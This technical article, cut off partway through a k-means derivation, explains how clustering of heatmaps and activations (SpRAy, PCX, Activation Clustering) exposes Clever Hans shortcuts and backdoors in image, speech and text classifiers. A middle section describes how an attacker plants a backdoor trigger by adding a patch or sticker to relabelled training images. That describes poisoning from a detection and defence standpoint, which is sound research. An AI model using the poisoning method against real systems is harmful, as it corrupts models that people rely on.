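# Detecting Clever Hans shortcuts in neural networks from the statistics of clusters

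## What is a Clever Hans shortcut, and why look for it in groups of examples?

A machine-learning model takes a Clever Hans shortcut when it reaches right answers by using a feature that happens to go with the correct label, instead of what its makers wanted it to recognise. For instance, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may respond to the drain that doctors have already put into the patient. One family of methods for finding such shortcuts sorts examples into groups according to what the model computes for them, then uses statistics of the groups to pick out the ones a person should look at.

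Clever Hans shortcuts are named after a horse that Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A commission of thirteen men watched the performances that September and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports that 90 to 100% of the horse's responses were right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% were right when the questioner did not. Pfungst also tested Hans with blinders. Hans got 89% right in the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but only two right in the 35 tests where he certainly could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the correct number.

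### Artifact, shortcut and reliance

An *artifact* is a feature of the data, such as a watermark, that is correlated with a label but irrelevant to the task. A *shortcut*, or Clever Hans strategy, is a model's use of an artifact to get its answers. *Reliance* can be tested, since a model relies on an artifact if adding or removing only that artifact changes the model's output. For Hans, the artifact was the head movement, and the blinders removed it from view.

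*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, formally defines spurious correlations and shortcuts. A task maps input features to a target, and the relevant features are those that can be used to solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

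By this definition, nothing in the data marks a feature as an artifact. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, where the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The water is an artifact if the task is to classify the bird, but if the task were to sort by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious. No statistic can settle which task is the real one, so someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide.

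Some spurious correlations also exist outside the dataset, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, for example when a photographer's signature appears on the pictures of only one class. Models learn both kinds. Training rewards low error, whichever features the model uses, so if an artifact is easier to learn or less noisy than the proper features, the model tends to rely on it.

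### Why test accuracy misses it

Months of public performances did not expose Hans, because his questioners normally knew the answers and gave him the cue. Ordinary test data can fail to expose a shortcut for a similar reason. Developers usually set aside part of one collection for testing and train on the rest, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a collection stand in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier that uses only the background would then score 95% on a test split.

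It would score 50% on a test set in which each background was equally common in both classes. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses decorrelated test sets like this, where the artifact is still present but spread evenly over the classes, because performance drops substantially when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. But only someone who already knows what the artifact is can build such a test set.

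The same goes for the simpler check of scoring a model separately on examples with and without the artifact. For example, a chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so it appears on X-rays of patients who already have the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A single overall score would not show that gap. In their own experiment, on the same public collection but with a different model, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled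 "no drain" but showed a drain. So the labels this check depends on may be poor even for an artifact that radiologists have known about for years.

### Activations and attribution maps

The alternative is to look inside the model. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and the *activations* are the numbers that a layer computes for that input. After some layers, a photograph's pixels have become a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and photographs that the network treats similarly tend to have similar lists.

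An *attribution map*, or heatmap, gives each part of the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. Much of the work on Clever Hans shortcuts gets its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts from the network's output for a class, say "horse", and shares that number out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At each step a neuron's share goes to the neurons below it in proportion to what each of them contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as

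$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the lower layer contributed to it. If a neuron with relevance 8 got 3 units of its input from one neuron and 1 unit from another, those two receive 6 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way down, so the pixel scores add up to the output that the method set out to explain.

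The resulting map is still an estimate. LRP has several variants that treat positive contributions differently, so the choice of variant can change the map. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) also note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that researchers can manipulate a model so that its attribution maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same.

### Why read the maps in groups

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut at a glance if the image contains the artifact, but often the image does not. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of about ten thousand photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag on roughly a fifth of the horse images, so someone who checks the heatmaps of five random horse images has about a one in three chance of seeing no tag. If an artifact is on 1% of the images, someone who checks fifty heatmaps will miss it about 60% of the time. Even if one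 heatmap does show a bright corner, it is easy to dismiss as noise.

Reading every heatmap is impractical when a data set has millions of images, and careful reading can miss shortcuts even in small data sets. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and did not notice that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the filler added along the borders to make a picture square. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The researchers found the pattern only after an algorithm had grouped the heatmaps.

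Grouping helps because a model can use the same shortcut on many examples. If it relies on the same watermark in two hundred images, their attribution maps will look much alike, and an algorithm can group them even if nobody thought to look for watermarks. A person then inspects only a handful of groups. By contrast, Anders and colleagues note that methods measuring a model's sensitivity to a named concept can only assess features the investigator has named or expected beforehand.

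A *cluster*, in what follows, is a group of examples whose activations or attribution maps are similar. Clustering algorithms differ in what they count as a group:

- K-means takes a number *k* from the user and places *k* centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It works best for compact, roundish groups.
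- Spectral clustering links each example to the ones most like it and then splits the web of links where few of them cross. To find the split it uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. It can follow groups of irregular shape.
- Density-based methods, of which DBSCAN is the best known, look for places where examples lie close together. They do not need the number of groups in advance, and they leave stragglers unassigned.

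All of these methods return groups whether or not the model has a shortcut. An *indicator* is used to choose which groups deserve attention. It is a number computed for a cluster or a class, such as its distance from the other examples, that flags a likely shortcut.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose an indicator flags a cluster in which every image has a ruler beside a skin lesion. We might then make three different claims. The first is that rulers correlate with a label, say melanoma, in this data set, which would be true even if nobody had trained a model on it. The second is that the network represents the ruler, meaning that one could tell from the activations of some layer whether a ruler is in the picture. The third is that the network's output relies on the ruler, which does not follow from the first two claims, even together.

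In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show that a network can represent a feature without relying on it. They trained a series of networks on a skin-lesion data set, one on images without any lenses and the others with an artificial microscope lens inserted into up to 90% of the melanoma images. They then estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the lens accounts for. The early layers encoded the lens both in the network trained without lenses and in one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, because the lens was present in the test images. The network trained without lenses filtered it out from the fourth layer before the output onwards, while in the other network the lens still accounted for a large share of the variation all the way to the output.

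Correlation in the data can also distort the measurement of what a network represents. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from a layer's activations whether the artifact is present. Rane and colleagues probed the clean network, which was trained on images without lenses, using sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, but the probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts they scored. The score rose because signs of melanoma, which the network does encode, had become a good way to guess whether a lens was present. The paper's own measure stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

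(Strictly, a network that never saw a lens in training cannot have learned the lens as a shortcut, but its output might still shift when someone pastes one in. Reliance in the sense used here needs that direct test.)

Clusters of activations have the same difficulty, because they reflect what a layer represents. Clusters of attribution maps are closer to the output, but they are built from estimates.

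### An example from clinical speech

The difference between these claims matters in medicine. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five clinical speech datasets widely used to develop and compare tools for detecting disorders from the voice. They trained classifiers on full recordings, on the first second alone, and on only the stretches where a detector found no speech. If the signs of the disorder are in the voice, the stretches without speech should be of little use.

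For TORGO, a collection for dysarthria (a disorder of muscle control that affects speech), one set of acoustic features gave a weighted F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.90 on the silences and 0.82 on the full recordings. Noise reduction lowered the score on the silences to 0.74. That would fit a cue in the background noise, but Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have identified the cues. TORGO also has only 15 speakers, so the fifth they held out for testing is about three people. By contrast, on MDVR-KCL, a collection for Parkinson's disease, the unprocessed silences scored lower than the full recordings with all three sets of features they tried. Another collection, UCLASS, has no healthy speakers, and the classifiers there predicted the recording location instead of a diagnosis.

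This is mostly evidence that, in some of these collections, something outside the speech correlates with the diagnosis. A classifier trained on silence has nothing else to use, while a model trained on full recordings may or may not rely on it. Still, a clinic could not tell from a good published score whether a screening tool responds to the patient's voice or to the room.

### Artifacts and backdoors

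Most of the artifacts described so far got into the data by accident. An attacker plants a backdoor trigger deliberately, by adding a small pattern, such as a coloured patch, to a few training images and changing their labels to a target class. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the target label whenever the patch appears, whatever else is in the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts this as a spurious correlation introduced by an adversary, which makes a backdoor a kind of shortcut.

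Anders and colleagues place more emphasis on the differences, using handwritten digits, some of them coloured blue, as an example. In the Clever Hans version, only digits of a single class are blue, and their labels are correct. In the backdoor version, the blue digits come from all the other classes and have been given the target label. Colour is then the only feature of those images that indicates the label, so the network has to use it. In the Clever Hans version, the digit's shape also indicates the label, and colour has a much weaker influence on the output.

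Researchers who test detection methods also add artifacts on purpose, so that they know what the method should find. These artifacts can follow either pattern. The microscope lens in the skin-lesion experiment followed the Clever Hans pattern because the melanomas kept their labels.

Some cluster indicators were first designed to defend against backdoors by finding examples that do not belong in their class. If an attacker adds a patch to the corner of a dog image and labels it "horse", its activations are unusual for a horse even apart from the patch. But an image of a real horse with a watermark may have activations close to those of all the other horses. For this reason, Anders and colleagues consider naturally occurring artifacts harder to detect.

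## How are a model's decisions sorted into clusters?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding in 2019 using Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which applies spectral clustering to the heatmaps of a whole class. Later methods cluster something other than heatmaps or form the groups differently.

### SpRAy step by step

The user picks a class, say "horse", and computes a heatmap for every image of that class with LRP. The user then shrinks each heatmap to the same small grid, 20 × 20 cells in the original experiments, by adding up the relevance inside each cell. This makes heatmaps from images of different shapes comparable and speeds up the later steps. The exact grid size seems to matter little, since Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells. With 20 × 20 cells, each heatmap becomes a list of 400 numbers, and the distance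 between two heatmaps is the straight-line distance between their lists.

The algorithm then links similar heatmaps. Call the heatmaps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. For each one it finds the $k$ nearest others and sets

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } h_i \text{, or the reverse} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The original experiments used $k = \log n$ neighbours per heatmap, which is about six for 400 heatmaps. The values $w_{ij}$ form an $n \times n$ table $W$.

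Links can also have strengths. Delzer and Bender describe a version that gives two linked heatmaps the weight

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The user sets $\sigma$, which controls how fast it falls. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried using distances on the links in place of plain ones, and the results were highly similar.

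From $W$ the algorithm builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ be the total weight of the links at heatmap $i$, and let $D$ be the matrix with $d_1, \dots, d_n$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

$$L = D - W.$$

To see why anyone would want this matrix, give every heatmap $i$ some number $x_i$. Then

$$x^\top L x = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

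Each linked pair adds the squared difference between its two numbers (the ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice). The total is zero only if the two numbers in every linked pair are equal. In that case, heatmaps connected by a chain of links must all have the same number, but two groups with no link between them can have different numbers.

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $x$ that $L$ only rescales, so that $Lx = \lambda x$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If we scale $x$ so that the squares of its entries add up to one, $\lambda$ equals the sum above. A small eigenvalue therefore means that the numbers in $x$ change little across links. The number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero equals the number of unconnected groups.

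Real heatmaps rarely split that cleanly, so the user sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for an *eigengap*, a large jump $|\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i|$ between consecutive eigenvalues. Four eigenvalues near zero followed by a much larger fifth suggest four clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate this with points drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, some of them are no longer zero, but the gap is still clear. At 0.8, the curves overlap so much that no clear gap remains, although the points still come from four sources.

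(For the actual experiments they used a normalised version, $L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which makes it possible to compare the eigenvalues of classes with different numbers of images.)

The algorithm places the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of a table. Row $i$ of the table is a much shorter description of heatmap $i$, and a standard method such as k-means sorts the rows into clusters. A person then looks at some images and heatmaps from each cluster and judges whether the highlighted regions are a valid basis for the model's decisions.

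Delzer and Bender point out that the original paper gives no explicit reason for not running k-means directly on the heatmaps. They guess that the aim was to capture irregularly shaped groups. For example, k-means would tend to split a chain in which each heatmap resembles the next but the two ends have little in common.

### An example with six heatmaps

Suppose heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 all light up in one corner of the picture, and heatmaps 4, 5 and 6 light up on the horse. Since $\log 6$ is about 1.8, take $k = 2$. Each heatmap's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its own group, so every heatmap has two links and the Laplacian is

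$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Two of them are zero, so there are two clusters. We can take $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$ as the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. If we place them side by side as columns, each row gives the new coordinates of one heatmap. Heatmaps 1 to 3 all become (1, 0) and heatmaps 4 to 6 all become (0, 1), so k-means can easily separate the two groups.

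Adding one stray link between heatmaps 3 and 4 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The single zero means that all six heatmaps now form one connected group, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two clusters. The second eigenvector is proportional to $(1, 1, 0.56, -0.56, -1, -1)$. Its signs put every heatmap in the right group, and the smaller magnitudes at positions 3 and 4 mark the two heatmaps joined by the stray link.

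### The horse pictures of PASCAL VOC

SpRAy's best-known result concerns a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than the deep network. It describes small patches of a picture by their edges, condenses the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to the list. On the horse class of PASCAL VOC 2007, it scored about as well as the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested beside it, with an average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100%) of 80.5% against the network's 81.6%.

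The eigenvalues of the Fisher vector heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, and the researchers identified four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and its rider. In another, it lay on wooden hurdles and other elements of show jumping. The other two both centred on the source tag, a small copyright line near the bottom left of the picture, with portrait pictures in one and landscape pictures in the other. The tag formed two clusters, presumably because it lands in different cells when pictures of different shapes are shrunk to the same grid. For the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single cluster.

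The tagged pictures, about a fifth of the class, came from the same horse-themed image site. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed to "horse". Across the test set, this classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses with the tag than of those without it, while the tag had little effect on the network.

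Heatmaps can reveal differences between models that a comparison of scores would miss. Both the neural network and the Fisher vector model did better on horse pictures with hurdles in them, so scores alone would suggest that both relied on the hurdles. But only the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles, while the network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. The network may have done better because pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, which is an easy view to recognize.

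The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps by hand, so the horse case shows that the clusters can recover a known artifact. The padding is better evidence that they can find an unknown one. The researchers also tested the padding's effect by replacing the usual kind, which repeats the pixels at the picture's edge, with other fillings. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without an aeroplane, a border of a fitting constant colour raised the aeroplane score.

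Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) later found in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag the rest, can also mistakenly focus on watermarks.

### What to cluster

SpRAy clusters heatmaps, but the same algorithm would run on any list of numbers. The choice decides what the clusters can mean:

| What is in the list | Examples end up together if | What the clusters can miss |
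|---|---|---|
| Raw input | they look or sound alike | whether the model uses what they share |
| Input heatmap | the same places contributed to the output | which feature mattered, if several occupy the same place |
| Activations | a layer represents them alike | whether the output depends on the shared feature |
| Relevance of internal concepts | the same neurons contributed to the output | where in the image the feature was |

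The aeroplane class shows the difference between clustering raw images and clustering heatmaps. Clustering the raw images separated aeroplanes in a clear blue sky from aeroplanes on the ground, a sensible grouping of photographs that gives no information about the network. Clustering the network's heatmaps also put some of the blue-sky pictures together, but because the heatmaps showed relevance on the padded strips at the top and bottom. For horses, the raw images formed a single cloud with no separate cluster for tagged images, because the tag covers very few pixels.

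Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that plays the video game Breakout. The raw frames formed many small clusters, mostly according to the moment in the game, because the wall of bricks slowly wears away. The heatmaps formed two or three clusters that match phases of play, such as the early game and the final stretch, when the ball bounces above the wall.

After the raw inputs, activations take the least extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. But they also contain features that later layers filter out, like the artificial lens in the skin-lesion experiment. Anders and colleagues tested a detection score based on activations, using a small grey patch as the artifact. For all images with one label, they found the direction in which the activations vary most and flagged the images furthest out along it. The score picked out the patched images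 perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) when the patch was a backdoor for the label "airplane", but did no better than chance when the patch was on a quarter of the real aeroplanes.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that activations work poorly in general. The score uses a single direction, and a clustering method that used more directions might have done better. The network may also have hardly used the patch on the real aeroplanes.

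### Features that overlap in the image

A heatmap of the input shows where the relevance is, so it works well for spotting a tag in a corner but is poor at distinguishing two features that occupy the same pixels. Suppose a network recognises a red zero by its colour and a white zero by its shape. In both cases the relevance is on the strokes of the digit, and the two heatmaps may look much the same.

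This problem has a partial solution for colour. A colour image has separate red, green and blue values at each pixel, and LRP gives each value its own score. People usually add the three scores to draw a heatmap. Anders and colleagues kept them separate in their experiments with coloured digits, so that relevance on a colour could affect the clusters. But texture has no input channel of its own. If a background texture and a colour cast both cover the entire picture, neither the location of the relevance nor its colour channel reliably distinguishes them.

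Delzer and Bender recommend taking the relevance scores from a deeper layer in such cases. One can stop LRP before it reaches the pixels and read off each neuron's relevance. Deeper layers tend to have separate neurons, or groups of neurons, for different high-level features. In a made-up example, a red zero might give 8 units of relevance to a neuron that responds to redness and 2 to one that responds to a closed curve, while a white zero might give them 1 and 9. At the pixel level, both zeros have a total relevance of 10 on the same strokes, but their scores at the deeper layer are far apart.

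Using deeper layers only helps if the network keeps the two features in separate neurons, and nobody knows beforehand which layer does this, if any. Deeper scores are also harder to read. A person can look at a heatmap of pixels, but a list of 512 neuron scores means nothing until someone works out what the neurons respond to. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy is still unreliable for complex features and very small groups, even with the option of using deeper layers.

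### Prototypes and the "carton" class

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method built entirely on such deeper scores. A *concept* here is whatever feature a neuron responds to, such as feathers or water. PCX also allows concepts spread over several neurons, but the experiments use single neurons. For each training image of a class, PCX records the relevance of every neuron in a chosen layer. The resulting list $\nu$ has one number per concept and describes how the network reached its answer for that image.

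PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists of each class. This is a clustering method that treats the data as a few overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape. For a class $c$ the model is

$$p_c(\nu) = \sum_{i} \pi_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, C_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cloud $i$, the covariance matrix $C_i$ describes how far and in which directions it spreads, and $\pi_i$ is its share of the whole, so that the shares add up to one. Each cloud is a *prototype*, a typical way in which the network arrives at that class. To show a prototype to a person, PCX displays the training image closest to the centre, together with pictures that illustrate its most relevant concepts.

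The same formula measures how unusual a decision is. If $\log p_c(\nu)$ is low, the network reached class $c$ in an unusual way, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one example from the paper, a flamingo picture scores slightly below normal because water counted for more, and the colour red for less, than in the prototype. Training images far from every prototype are outliers, and sometimes several similar ones form an outlier cluster.

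Dreyer and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a grey watermark in Chinese characters, laid over the whole picture. The artifact was therefore part of the network's most typical way of recognising a carton. The outlier cluster contained images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network had used features of the cat as evidence for the carton.

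Searches for shortcuts usually start with outliers, as Dreyer and colleagues remark. That suits the horse pictures with the source tag but not the carton pictures, where someone who examined only the outliers would have found the cats and missed the watermark. If most of a class shares an artifact, the artifact is normal for that class, so an unusual position is the wrong thing to look for.

Whether a group counts as an outlier also depends on the settings. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted more prototypes to the carton class, the cats got their own prototype. Anders and colleagues had earlier clustered heatmaps of the same class with SpRAy and found a Chinese watermark among the clusters that lie well apart from the other images. Apparently, the watermark matters to the network in both analyses but is an outlier only in the SpRAy one.

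PCX also offers some evidence on the choice between activations and relevance. Dreyer and colleagues pooled eight related animal classes, fitted eight clouds, and checked how many new images fell into the right one. With relevance from one common variant of LRP, 56 to 71% did, depending on the network, compared with 25 to 42% with activations and 12.5% by chance. Images from a class that did not belong were also easier to detect with relevance.

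I expect part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because LRP starts from the output for a particular class and so carries information about the class that activations lack. Sorting animals by species also doesn't show that a method can find a watermark within one species. Activations, however, gave more repeatable prototypes when the researchers refitted them on different parts of the data. The best activation variant scored about 99 out of 100 for similarity on all three networks, compared with 91 to 96 for relevance.

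### How the settings change the clusters

How far apart the clusters lie depends heavily on the layer where SpRAy is applied. Anders and colleagues ran it at the input and at several deeper layers of VGG16, a standard image network, and measured the distance between clusters with a separability score that they also use to rank classes. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the clusters were furthest apart at the input. The most distinct clusters there were repeated renderings of one laptop from the same angle, and bicycle pictures with a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the clusters were furthest apart at a middle layer, where one cluster consisted of bare male torsos.

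The researchers conclude that simple artifacts separate best near the input and complex ones in deeper layers. This is plausible, and their attempts to remove artifacts from the network support it. Removing a jigsaw pattern worked best at the input, and removing a mannequin's head worked best at a deep layer. But the conclusion is based on a handful of examples that the researchers selected. Someone looking for an unknown artifact doesn't know how complex it is, so it makes sense to try several layers.

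The number of clusters also affects whether a shortcut is noticed. Too few clusters can merge a small group that uses a shortcut into a larger one, as happened with the cats, while too many can split one shortcut into pieces that may each look too small to investigate. Anders and colleagues run the clustering with a range of cluster counts, from 2 to 32, instead of picking a single number. As the number of prototypes in PCX grows, they sort new images better but become less stable from one part of the data to another.

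The clusters also depend on how the method measures distance. Plain k-means measures it the same way in every direction. A Gaussian mixture accounts for the shape of each cluster, so a value that would be extreme for one concept can be ordinary for another. Dreyer and colleagues found that this improved both the sorting and the detection of outliers, but it requires a lot of data. With 512 neurons, a single covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

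Papers on these methods usually show their clusters in a scatter plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, algorithms that reduce long lists of numbers to two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. The plots are useful for browsing, but they are weak evidence that clusters exist. The algorithms have to distort other distances to keep neighbours together, so a wide gap in the plot may not reflect a wide gap in the data. The plot can also change with the algorithm's settings.

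In SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their t-SNE plots from the table of links $W$, which had also produced the clusters. With links of 0 and 1, t-SNE receives only two distances, a short one for linked heatmaps and a very long one for all others. The coloured clusters are therefore almost guaranteed to match the islands in the plot, so a match does not confirm them. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the t-SNE step as optional and not strictly part of the analysis. The eigenvalues are better evidence of separate groups, and so is a cluster that reappears in a different layer or a new sample of images.

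## What do the size and separation of a cluster reveal?

The simplest things to measure about a cluster are how many examples it holds and how far it lies from the rest of its class. Researchers who defend networks against backdoors turned both into tests early on. Their task is easier than detecting Clever Hans shortcuts in one respect, because an attacker's images carry wrong labels.

### Activation Clustering

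*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network reaches the same answer in two different ways. If the training data contain stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit", the network learns to answer "speed limit" both when it recognises the features of a real speed-limit sign and when it recognises a stop sign plus a sticker. The activations for the two kinds of image should therefore differ.

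The method first trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and keeps the activations of the last hidden layer. It then treats each class separately. Each example's activations form a very long list of numbers, and distances between such lists are a poor guide to similarity. The method therefore shortens each list to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Finally, k-means splits the class into two clusters.

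K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the result. The one that takes the least computation is to check relative size. If nobody could have poisoned more than, say, 20% of a class, a cluster with less than 20% of the examples is suspect. The one that takes the most computation is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. Let $l$ be the number it assigns to the class on their label and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The new network should classify poisoned stop signs as stop signs, even though they are labelled as another class, which makes $l/p$ small. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below 1.

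The remaining test uses the silhouette score, a general measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

which lies between −1 and 1, and the score of the class is the average over all its examples. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well. In that case, Chen and colleagues take the smaller cluster to be the poisoned one.

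For instance, suppose each example is a single number and the clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {8, 10}. The example at 2 is on average 1 away from the others in its cluster and 7 away from those in the other cluster, so its silhouette is (7 − 1)/7, or 0.86. The average over all five examples is 0.77. The evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 have no groups, but splitting them in the middle still gives an average silhouette of 0.51. A score of 0.5 therefore means little unless we know the score for clean data.

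### Results on digits, signs and reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, traffic signs filmed from a moving car, and film reviews. When a tenth of each digit class was poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with only 58.6% when the raw images were clustered the same way. The separation was perfect on the signs and the reviews. The method also still separated poisoned from legitimate images when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to see whether k-means would split the class by digit instead.

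Finding the right clusters is only half the job, since a defender doesn't know which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version:

| Test | Ten poisoned classes | The same classes, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9 to 29% | 30 to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
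| Retraining ratio $l/p$ | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only the retraining test separates the two columns by a wide margin, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend it. Relative size also separates them, but by just one percentage point, and the poisoned shares mostly reflect how much poisoned data the researchers chose to add.

The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but one can only choose that threshold after learning which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or preferably a value measured on data known to be clean.

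### The threshold does not carry over

In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tried the silhouette test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They prepared 18 backdoor attacks, in which poisoned images made up roughly a tenth of the target class. For each attack, they trained a wide and a compact version of the same network design.

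On clean digits, no class had scored above 0.11. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the highest-scoring class reached 0.52 with the wide network, 0.29 with the compact one, and 0.23 and 0.24 with two other designs. A threshold of 0.15 would have raised false alarms with all four designs. Xiang and colleagues instead gave Activation Clustering its most favourable threshold, the lowest that raised no false alarm on clean data. With the wide network, the test still missed more than half the attacks.

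The baseline varies even when the same design is trained on the same data. Xiang and colleagues trained the wide network on the clean photographs six times, and the highest silhouette score in each run ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A test calibrated on one clean run could easily give the wrong result on the next.

The clustering mostly separated the backdoor images from the clean ones. When the researchers specified which class was poisoned, the smaller cluster in the wide network held between 79% and 99% of the backdoor images, depending on the attack. For 14 of the 18 attacks, it held less than 1% of the clean images. But the silhouette score could not distinguish a poisoned class from a clean one that happened to split well.

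With the compact network, the clusters also often failed to separate backdoor images from clean ones. In the worst case, the smaller cluster held 23% of the backdoor images and 42% of the clean images. Xiang and colleagues explain that the backdoor images lay close to the clean ones and were far fewer, so k-means split the class by its natural variation.

A little arithmetic shows why small groups lose out. K-means picks the split that most reduces the squared distances from examples to their centres. If a split puts a share $p$ of the class in one cluster, and the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the reduction per example is

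$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

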